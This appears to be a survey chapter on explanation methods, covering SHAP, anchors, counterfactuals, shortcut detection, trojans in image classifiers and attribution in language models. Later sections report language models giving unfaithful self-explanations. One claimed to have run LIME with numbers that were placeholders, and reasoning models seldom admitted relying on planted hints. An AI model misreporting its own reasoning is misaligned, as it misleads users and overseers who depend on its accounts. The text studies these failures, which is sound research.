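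SHAP can also be fooled, even though it queries inputs from all over the data. Apart from the overall average, the Shapley values at x₀ depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough decision tree can therefore give each sampled input any output without changing the Shapley values at x₀. It puts each sampled input in its own tiny box, keeps the outputs the same for inputs that share a feature value with x₀, and adjusts one further region to restore the average.

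More surprisingly, the same is true of additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP works best on additive models because it recovers each feature's curve. But a single explanation gives only one point on each curve, measured from the average, so it could not distinguish models D, E and F.

The result for two features that always agree has a different cause. Günther and colleagues divide a square into a grid of cells and consider functions that are constant on each cell. SHAP is informative about these functions if the data cover the whole square. If all the data lie on the diagonal and the reader already knows the average output, SHAP is completely uninformative, because the scores at x₀ depend on cells in its row and column that contain no data. A model could have any outputs along the diagonal and still produce the same scores, given suitable values in those empty cells. Querying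 the model outside the data therefore makes the explanation useless even for ordinary inputs.

Anchors fail in a simpler way. If a rule holds for 95% of the applicants it covers, the other 5% are exceptions, and these can fall wherever the sample requires. An anchor with 100% precision has no exceptions, so the reader knows the decision for every applicant it covers.

Counterfactuals also differ in how much they reveal about other inputs. If the bank can prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one to the applicant x₀, it knows that every application closer to x₀ gets the same decision as x₀. Without that proof, it knows only the decision for the counterfactual itself. Finding the nearest counterfactual that changes a single feature rarely helps with other applicants, because a random applicant almost never matches x₀ on all the other features.

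| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited steepness; polynomials of any degree | Linear functions; functions with limited steepness and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
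| Anchor, precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not proved nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited steepness, if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, proved nearest | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

Only the two kinds of explanation that need a proof work without any limit on the model. The solvers used in logical tracing can supply that proof for some models. A sufficient reason is a perfect anchor as long as real applicants share the values it fixes. A reason that fixes debt at exactly £9,000 covers hardly anyone, and a range of debts would be more informative.

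### Limits that make an explanation informative

A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a tree of depth ten can produce at most 1,024 different outputs. If a sample is complicated enough to use all the leaves, none remain to restore the average. The reader can then rule out some patterns of behaviour because they contradict the SHAP scores.

For gradients, the reader needs a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. Suppose the gradient shows that each extra £1,000 of debt lowers the woman's score by 0.05, and the reader knows that this slope changes by at most β for every £1,000. Paying off t thousand pounds then raises her score by

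0.05t, plus or minus βt²/2

If β is 0.005, paying off £3,000 takes her to between 0.478 and 0.523, which may not be enough. Paying off £3,700 takes her to at least 0.50, so the bank could promise her the loan. If β is 0.01, the gradient is still informative but doesn't help her, because the lower limit peaks at 0.475 and then falls, so no repayment guarantees approval.

A limit on how steeply the score can change similarly lets a counterfactual guarantee the outcome for nearby inputs. Suppose the bank's counterfactual is a debt of £5,000 with a score of 0.55, and the score never changes by more than 0.05 per £1,000 of debt. The same application must then succeed with any debt from £4,000 to £6,000. The nearest counterfactual only just reaches the threshold, so its guarantee covers only that exact input.

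Other kinds of knowledge can narrow down the possible models. If the bank guarantees that a larger debt never raises anybody's score, the woman can rule out model E but not model F. She then knows that paying off debt won't lower her score, but not whether it will raise it.

The bank can also provide a guarantee about the explanation instead of the model. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how much the gradient can change within that radius. The stability tests described earlier don't provide this guarantee, because they compare explanations at a few nearby inputs rather than covering every input within the radius. The woman can use a limit on the model, such as a shallow tree, or a limit on the explanation only if the bank tells her about it.

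### Collecting many explanations

In the example with five levels of debt, combining explanations can reveal the model even if each one reveals little. An applicant who owes £6,000 gets a Shapley value for debt of 0 from model D, −0.30 from model E and −0.15 from model F, so a second explanation is enough to tell the three apart.

When features are continuous, however, Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations can be as uninformative as one. A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation by changing its behaviour in a tiny region around the explained input, and its behaviour everywhere else can be arbitrary.

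Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose the bank refuses 90% of applicants with debts above £8,000, and a narrower anchor covers a fifth of those applicants with a precision of only 50%. Half of that fifth is 10% of the group, which accounts for everyone in the group whom the bank approves. The bank therefore refuses everyone in the other four fifths, so combining the two imperfect anchors gives one with 100% precision.

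Scientists often drop the features whose SHAP values have the smallest average size, but this can remove a feature that affects the model's output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct an example in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data form a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output clearly varies with both features. Yet the first feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, because the model's outputs off the ring cancel its effect.

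As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. The shuffled data contain every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur in the original data. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for all of these combinations if and only if the model ignores the feature on all of them. A small average SHAP value also limits how much dropping the feature can matter. They also prove a version for KernelSHAP, which holds however badly it approximates the true Shapley values.

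An example with two yes/no features shows the effect. Suppose a model gives a score of 0 to applicants with neither a job nor an account, 1 to those with both, 1 to those with only a job and 2 to those with only an account. With the bank's records, where the two features always agree, the job gets a Shapley value of zero for every applicant. After shuffling, all four combinations occur, and the job's Shapley value is either 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the combination.

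Shuffling deliberately adds off-data inputs, which earlier sections treated mainly as a source of error. Here they help, because they reveal influence that a feature has only outside the data. The drawback is that they make the bank more cautious about dropping features. In this example, the account alone predicts every past score, so the bank could have dropped the job without changing any of them, but the shuffled scores would lead it to keep both.

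This guarantee is consistent with the theorem about many explanations. The theorem allows a model to behave unexpectedly around a finite number of explained inputs, whereas the exact result for zero scores requires the scores for every possible combination.

### What the definition leaves out

An explanation can be useful even if it is "uninformative" in this narrow sense. If the bank refuses 95% of the applicants covered by an anchor's rule, a reader can be 95% sure that a randomly chosen one of them was refused. The anchor still counts as uninformative because a model could accept every applicant in a finite sample, however unlikely that is. Günther and colleagues leave to future work a definition in which readers can rule out models with high probability rather than certainty.

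An explanation can count as "informative" and still reveal very little. It only has to narrow down how the model could behave in some region with a positive probability, however small. For example, a collection of 1,000 trees, each ten questions deep, can be written as a single tree at most 10,000 questions deep. SHAP is technically informative about the class of trees with that depth limit, but a tree that deep could fit almost any dataset. The theorem guarantees only that the scores rule out some possible behaviour, which may not be behaviour an applicant cares about. The paper doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains, and it describes informativeness as necessary but "by no means sufficient".

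The theorems also apply only to tabular data, not to images or text, and most of them assume continuous features. A model with a handful of yes/no features has few possible inputs, so even one explanation can cover a good part of them, as the scores for model A did.

Explanations can still help find bugs. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting", the researchers didn't need a guarantee, because they could check the training data. An explanation that only suggests where to look can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, but an applicant who spends £3,000 because of an explanation needs it to be right.

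### Near the training data and far from it

Explanations can be unreliable for familiar inputs as well as strange ones. Models D, E and F differ at levels of debt that a fifth of past applicants had. Most of Günther and colleagues' results hold for any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the inputs, so they apply to last year's applicants as much as to next year's.

The other evidence available changes with distance from the training data. Near that data, the bank has records with known outcomes and can estimate how often a rule holds for the people it usually sees. These estimates depend on the mix of applicants. In the bank's records, "has an account" meets the formal definition of a perfect anchor for model A, but it fails for the first person who applies with an account and no job.

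A limit on the model's complexity supports conclusions about more distant inputs if it holds everywhere, as a limit on a tree's depth does. A limit estimated only from the slopes at past applicants is no more reliable than the rule about accounts. Even a limit that holds everywhere may leave a wide range of possible scores for distant inputs. If β is 0.005 and the woman pays off £3,000, her score is uncertain by about 0.02 either way. If she pays off all £9,000, it could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00.

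A limit on the current model also doesn't determine how the next one will divide credit between correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. The core proof takes four lines and has been verified by the proof checker Lean. It needs only that there are equally good models, such as A and B, that rank two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking puts the job first for A and the account first for B, so it changes if the bank retrains and gets the other model. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unordered.

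The size of the effect depends on the kind of model. For two equally useful features with correlation ρ in boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between their attributions, although the formula needed a correction to match measured ratios. At a correlation of 0.9, the uncorrected formula gives one feature about five times as much credit as the other. The lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to drop redundant features, can give all the credit to one of them. Averaging the scores of many separately trained models makes them more stable. Averaged over models A and B, the interventional score is 1/4 for the job and 1/4 for the account. This average is the same after every retraining, but it doesn't describe either model.

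## When conditions differ from the training data

Models A, B and C are a small example of underspecification, where the same data and training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-back cases but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports it in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, among other fields. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring it by how many different models one can train to fit the same data.

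Explanations can distinguish some of these models, such as A and B, which have different gradients. But a method that keeps to the values in the records cannot distinguish models that differ only in how they use a feature that never changed in those records.

### A feature that never varied

Suppose the bank's records include the central bank's interest rate, which was 0.5% for the whole period. (The figures are invented.) A neural network starts training with random weights, including those applied to the interest rate. Because the rate never changes in the records, training can't separate its effect from a fixed amount added to every score, so some of its random starting effect may remain. Two models might both give the woman 0.35, even though one ignores the rate and the other subtracts 0.10 for every percentage point above 0.5%. If the rate rises to 2.5%, the first model still gives her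 0.35, but the second gives her 0.15.

Her Shapley value for the interest rate is zero under both models, whichever rule the program uses for absent features, because every substitute value is also 0.5%. Permutation importance is also zero, since shuffling identical values changes nothing. A counterfactual search limited to recorded values will never change the rate. A gradient or a proof over all inputs would distinguish the two models, but only because both take account of rates outside the records. An analyst who thought of the problem could also enter 2.5% and run the model.

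### Cues that predict the label for the wrong reason

A feature that varies only together with the right answer is almost as hard to judge as one that never varies. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as a tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A model that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals people gave unintentionally.

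Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how much a shortcut can harm a network's performance. They collected 4,800 photos of dogs and 4,800 of cats and made three versions of the dataset. In one, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The table shows how well networks trained on each version ranked dogs above cats in new images, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing.

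| Watermark in training images | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The network in the top row scores highest on images with the watermark mostly on dogs and lowest in both of the other tests, so someone who ran only the first test would choose it. In a second study, photographs of animals and vehicles had labels linked to their overall brightness, and the score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 once that link was gone.

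### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal that a network relied on a spurious cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images the network had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them to the cue's class. For the comparison networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

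They then measured how similar the attribution maps were to one another, and to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag visible, network relies on it: similarity to ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
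| Tag visible, network does not rely on it: similarity to ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag not visible: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag nearly as much when the network doesn't rely on it as when it does, so a doctor who saw the tag highlighted could easily draw the wrong conclusion. None of the methods reliably revealed the network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

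The bottom row covers a user who has no images with the tag. Guided Backpropagation gives similar maps for the two networks, so this user would see nothing wrong. The other methods give noticeably different maps, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues from such comparisons that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. However, the comparison needs a second network trained without the cue. Researchers who planted the cue have one, but a hospital that bought a single network usually doesn't.

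An attribution map also can't highlight something that is missing from the image. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, the GradCAM map could not show why. The researchers had to trace the error to the training images.

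Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been told about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the network.

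Among those who had been told, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad maps, and only TCAV lowered it to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chose beforehand, such as stripes, so it can confirm a user's suspicion but is unlikely to alert a user who has none.

### Highlights that do not depend on training

Clark and colleagues examined the false alarms more closely. They made one copy of each test image with the watermark and one without, and ran four attribution methods on networks from all three versions of the dataset. One method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels; they used two variants.

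Whichever images the network had been trained on, the watermark's area got about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was visible and about the average when it wasn't. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermarks in the training images were mostly on dogs or on half the images of each species explained at most 3%. A visible watermark got the most importance in networks trained on images without watermarks.

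The researchers then reversed how the images stored brightness, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The pictures were unchanged, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based way of estimating Shapley values, and one variant of LRP gave the area less importance when it contained the watermark than when it didn't. This resembles the problem with a black baseline in Integrated Gradients, where pixels stored as zero cannot get any credit.

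Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may be deserved, because it did affect the output of the networks trained without watermarks. They scored 89.8 on clean images but only 84.7 when most of the dogs had a watermark. Clark and colleagues also used one type of network and each method's default settings, and they ignored the sign of each score, which might have shown that the watermark counted towards "dog". Even so, the size of the scores did very little to help a user tell a learned shortcut from a conspicuous distraction.

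### Triggers hidden in a network

A trojan is a fault deliberately trained into a network so that a particular feature, the trigger, produces a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. The triggers were small pictures pasted into an image, changes to the style of the whole image, or everyday objects. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have given little sign that anything was wrong.

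The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on two networks, using images that already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's position. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently did better than a simple edge detector. Five others, including LIME and plain gradients, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

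The test was easy in that it used images containing the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have. But the scoring was strict. A map that highlighted only one corner of the trigger would score badly, even though that might be enough to make a person suspicious. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how often attribution maps would help someone find a trigger.

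Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people about a different kind of tool, feature synthesis, which generates images from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer. It therefore doesn't need examples of the trigger. Participants looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants using any single tool were right no more than 50% of the time overall. None of the tools worked when the trigger was a change of style. Casper and colleagues add that real faults may be harder to find than trojans, because networks tend to learn trojans very strongly.

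### Can attribution reveal anything new?

Casper and colleagues conclude that methods that depend on a dataset can't reveal much about conditions far from that data. Attribution, for example, shows which features of an existing input the model responds to, but not how it would respond to a feature that none of the user's inputs contain. They also argue that a user who has the relevant data could often learn as much by looking at the model's outputs on it.

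The first part of this argument is convincing for hidden triggers and for the constant interest rate. The second part is weaker for shortcuts, because the cue is already in the data and nobody has noticed it. If the test images contain the same cue, the model gets most of them right, and its outputs give little reason for concern. An attribution map can draw attention to the cue even in an image the model classified correctly.

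This has happened several times, including in the newsgroup messages where LIME highlighted "Posting". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes other cases found in audits with explanation methods. An image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In medicine, a network for detecting pneumonia relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and cancer detectors relied on how a particular laboratory stained its slides.

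In most of these cases, a person could see the cue and recognise it as irrelevant. It also helps a great deal if the data contain examples in which the cue and the real feature don't occur together. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. For one photograph of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the map showed the mouth as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark as evidence against it, so the two influences were easy to tell apart.

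Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a map for every image and groups similar maps, so a person can look for such an image by inspecting the groups instead of thousands of individual maps. Delzer and Bender show how this works with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all the other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two groups, one where the network had used the colour and another where it had used the shape.

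If every zero had been red, there would have been no white zeros to form the second group. A single map wouldn't have helped much either, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. The same difficulty arises in the lending records, where nobody has a job without an account. Real datasets often contain a few exceptions to the pattern. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled when the exceptions were very rare or the features were complex.

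Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the original horse study and found that a watermark stands out in the map whether or not the network has learned to rely on it. The horse map was a good reason to investigate the tag, but it was not proof of a shortcut. Better evidence comes from checking whether the tag is more common on photographs of horses, and from adding or removing it and running the network again.

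Several recent methods summarise maps over a whole dataset:

- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the scores within meaningful regions of each image, and found reliance on a shortcut that had hardly any effect on accuracy.
- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models.
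- *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that such summaries assume a shortcut works the same way in every image. If the network relies on it in only some of them, an average can hide it.

Another approach is to create the missing examples. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have used saliency maps to find visible shortcuts in medical images, but only by reviewing large numbers of maps. It instead uses a generative model to alter chest X-rays, so that researchers can see how a diagnostic network responds. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that had learned a shortcut. Generating counterfactual images and adding them to the training data was the most consistently effective. The bank could similarly collect some cases of people with a job and no account, and find out whether they repay.

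### Using explanations to notice a change

Explanations can also help the bank detect that its applicants have changed. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose the following test:

1. Calculate Shapley values for a set of past cases that were not used in training, and for a set of new cases.
2. Label each case's scores "old" or "new", and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.
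3. Test the classifier on scores it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, there is no sign that the model is treating the new cases differently. If it does better, its coefficients show which features are responsible.

A test on the inputs can flag a change in a feature that the model ignores. With interventional filling-in, such a feature has a Shapley value of zero before and after the change, so it doesn't affect a test on the Shapley values. A test on the predictions can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose that new applicants earn £10,000 more than the old ones and owe £2,000 more. The linear lending model adds 0.10 for the extra income and subtracts 0.10 for the extra debt, so the scores stay the same. But the Shapley values for income and debt both change, and the classifier can detect that.

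*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compared this test with seven alternatives. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two artificial features. Another trained a model on US income data from one ethnic group, then gradually added people from a group absent from the training data. A good indicator should rise steadily as the change grows. The table gives the correlation between each indicator and the size of the change for boosted trees; 1 is the best possible result.

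| Indicator | Artificial data | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Change in the ranking of features | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Statistical test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Explanation shift did well in both experiments, but its advantage over monitoring the predictions was small. On the income data, a statistical test on the inputs did just as well. The large gap on the artificial data may be due mainly to the limits of the alternatives, because tests that look at each feature separately can't detect a change in how two features are related. Explanation shift had a larger advantage when the income model was a logistic regression. Its correlation stayed at 0.98, while that of the classifier trained on predictions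 fell to 0.67.

The test also helps identify possible causes. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from places including California and Puerto Rico. California differed least and Puerto Rico most. Citizenship status was the feature most responsible for Puerto Rico's difference.

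Noticing a change like this is much easier than predicting its consequences. The test only has to find a difference between two sets of explanations. It gets the second set by running the model on people who have already applied, so it gives no forecast for people who haven't.

The method also can't show whether the model's decisions are still good. If a recession makes people with £9,000 of debt more likely to default, their applications look the same as before, and so do the model's scores and explanations. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of change or predict a loss of accuracy. To detect the change, the bank would need to know which borrowers had repaid.

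The test can even miss a new kind of applicant. Suppose people with a permanent job and no account, (1,0), start applying, and the program fills in absent features with whole records from the old data. Under model C, their Shapley values are 0 for the job and −1/2 for the account. No past applicant had those values, so the classifier can pick them out. Under model A, their values are 1/2 and 0, the same as for past applicants with both a job and an account. If the share of applicants accepted stays the same, the test detects no change, although the bank is now lending to people whose repayment it knows nothing about. Counting the applicants without an account would have revealed the change.

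## The same methods applied to language models

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Feature attribution can treat each token of the prompt as a feature, but it works by dividing a number among the features, and the model's answer is text.

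### Turning an answer into a number

The usual solution is to keep the answer fixed and measure its probability. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_L, the score is

F(x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Suppose a bank describes the woman with £9,000 of debt in a paragraph, and a language model answers "Refused". If the probability of that word is 0.8 with the full paragraph and 0.2 with the debt hidden, hiding the debt lowers F by log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39. (These figures are invented.)

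F depends on the exact wording. If hiding the debt leads the model to write "Declined" instead, F falls sharply even though the decision is the same. In an answer of several hundred tokens, much of the score may reflect phrasing.

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets. Methods that need less computation hide one token at a time or use LIME. Deleting "28,000" leaves "She earns £ a year", which is unlike the text the model was trained on. Deleting "no" from "no missed payments" leaves ordinary English with the opposite meaning, so a realistic input can mislead too. *Noiser* (2025) argues that text is harder to alter safely than images, because changing even one token can take the input outside the training distribution.

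*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method that replaces each token with plausible alternatives. This resembles conditional filling-in, and the score depends on the alternatives chosen.

### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which causes a further problem for attribution. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing attribution method to the answers of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. When the model reasoned first, over 90% of the importance went to its own reasoning, and the share of key prompt tokens among the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%. The paper's method, FlashTrace, scores the reasoning tokens and then traces the important ones back to the prompt. It handles a whole span of text in one pass and was over 130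 times faster than existing methods.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, take a different approach, scoring the reasoning and the answer together. Their method works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt followed by its stored response, and calculate F.
2. Replace all the prompt tokens to be explained with the marker that normally ends a text. Keep the response the same and calculate F again. The scores will divide up the difference.
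3. Work backwards through the network. At each operation, use the slope between its values in the two runs, instead of the gradient at one of them.
4. For each prompt token, multiply the resulting slopes by the change in the numbers that represent the token, and add up the products.

The slope in step 3 avoids the flat-region problem. The slope between 0 and 2 is 1/2 for the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Multiplying that slope by the change of 2 gives the full difference of 1. Where the network multiplies two values that both change, DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally. If 2 × 3 becomes 4 × 5, the first number gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the second gets 2 × 3 = 6, for a total increase of 14. This is a Shapley split for that one multiplication, but the final token scores are not Shapley values for the whole model.

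Explaining 16 responses took 11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 for FlashTrace, and used up to 18.8 GB of memory. The table shows some results for Qwen3-8B. The deletion test tracks F, and lower values are better. "Evidence found" is the share of the relevant passages among the top-scoring 10% of tokens.

| Task | Deletion: FlashTrace | Deletion: DeltaTrace | Evidence found: FlashTrace | Evidence found: DeltaTrace |
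|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Look up eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find two values of one key | 0.069 | 0.060 | 53% | 78% |
| Follow a short chain of variables | 0.132 | 0.100 | 72% | 94% |
| Solve mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. However, the test hides tokens with the same end marker that DeltaTrace uses in step 2, so it partly checks whether the method does what it was designed to do. Both the method and the test also rely on off-data inputs, because almost no real text contains a row of end markers followed by a detailed answer. Other deletion tests have a different bias. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that if a token's score sets its chance of being kept, a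 method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone.

### Asking the model to explain itself

DeltaTrace needs access to the network's internals, but anybody can ask a language model why it gave an answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations from Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Each model had to give its decision, a score for each field or word, and a changed pair of records that would reverse the decision.

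The scores were often unstable. The researchers asked for them with three different prompts and compared the resulting rankings of the fields, using a correlation where 1 means full agreement. The correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

To measure faithfulness, they used a deletion test that tracked the model's accuracy. The area under the curve was 0.15 to 0.32 for self-explanations and consistently below 0.1 for separate post-hoc methods, where lower is better. The changed records reversed the model's decision in 63% to 81% of cases when the model proposed them, compared with 82% to 100% for post-hoc methods. (These ranges are for whole fields.)

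One post-hoc method, CERTA, scored 100% throughout. It copies values from another record until the model's decision changes, so it has already tested its answer on the model. The self-explanations were not tested this way. The comparison is a fair guide to which explanation to trust, but it is weaker evidence of how much a model could report about itself if it could test its own suggestions.

The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. None of the models had run a formal attribution method, but ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME and gave formulas. In several cases, however, it wrote that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and stated that it had not run the full method. Llama's descriptions changed from one record to the next.

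Post-hoc methods cost far more because every altered record requires another query. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, Ellmer:

1. Ask the model for a self-explanation with each of the three prompts.
2. Keep the features that appear most often among the top scores, up to half the fields or five words. Add more if their scores sum to less than 0.5.
3. Run a post-hoc method that changes only those features.

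With CERTA in step 3, Ellmer's faithfulness was within 0.01 of CERTA's on average, and all its changed records reversed the decision. The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to tenfold, while its results section gives ten to a hundred times fewer tokens. The self-explanations only have to suggest which fields to test, so errors in their exact scores matter less. But if all three omit an important field, the search may never test it.

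Larger models are better at writing counterfactuals for their own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size raised the share of edits that reversed the model's prediction by 12 percentage points. Asking the model to identify the key words first made its edits smaller and closer to what people had marked as relevant, but less faithful, because fewer of them reversed the prediction.

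### Predicting other answers from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help predict a model's answers to related questions. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient who may have heart disease. Eighteen models made a decision about each description and explained it. Five other language models then predicted the decision for a similar real record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

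gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 0.35. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations were informative in the everyday sense. These gains are compatible with Teofili and colleagues' results, because an explanation can improve a prediction without giving accurate scores for every field.

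Most of the gain did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Replacing a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 0.02 to 0.04. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of taking no active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women were swapped.

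### Written reasoning as a trace

The reasoning that a model writes before answering resembles a logical trace because it lists steps that lead to a conclusion. In a decision tree, the path is the computation, but a language model's answer can also depend directly on the prompt, bypassing the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning was necessary. To find out, someone has to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

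Researchers can instead change the prompt by adding a hint towards a particular answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues argue that planted hints influence newer models less often, so this test is becoming less informative.

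Tests that change the reasoning take several forms, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists:

- Early answering: ask for the answer without the reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Adding mistakes: insert an error and see whether the answer changes.
- Paraphrasing: reword the reasoning but keep its meaning.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens.

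The results are easy to misread because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. If the prompt and the reasoning are each enough to produce the answer, removing the reasoning changes nothing, just as "1 OR 1" stays 1 when one input becomes 0. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will also keep its answer. *RFEval* (2026) allows for this by counting changes in the later reasoning as well as in the answer, and by checking that the whole response is consistent.

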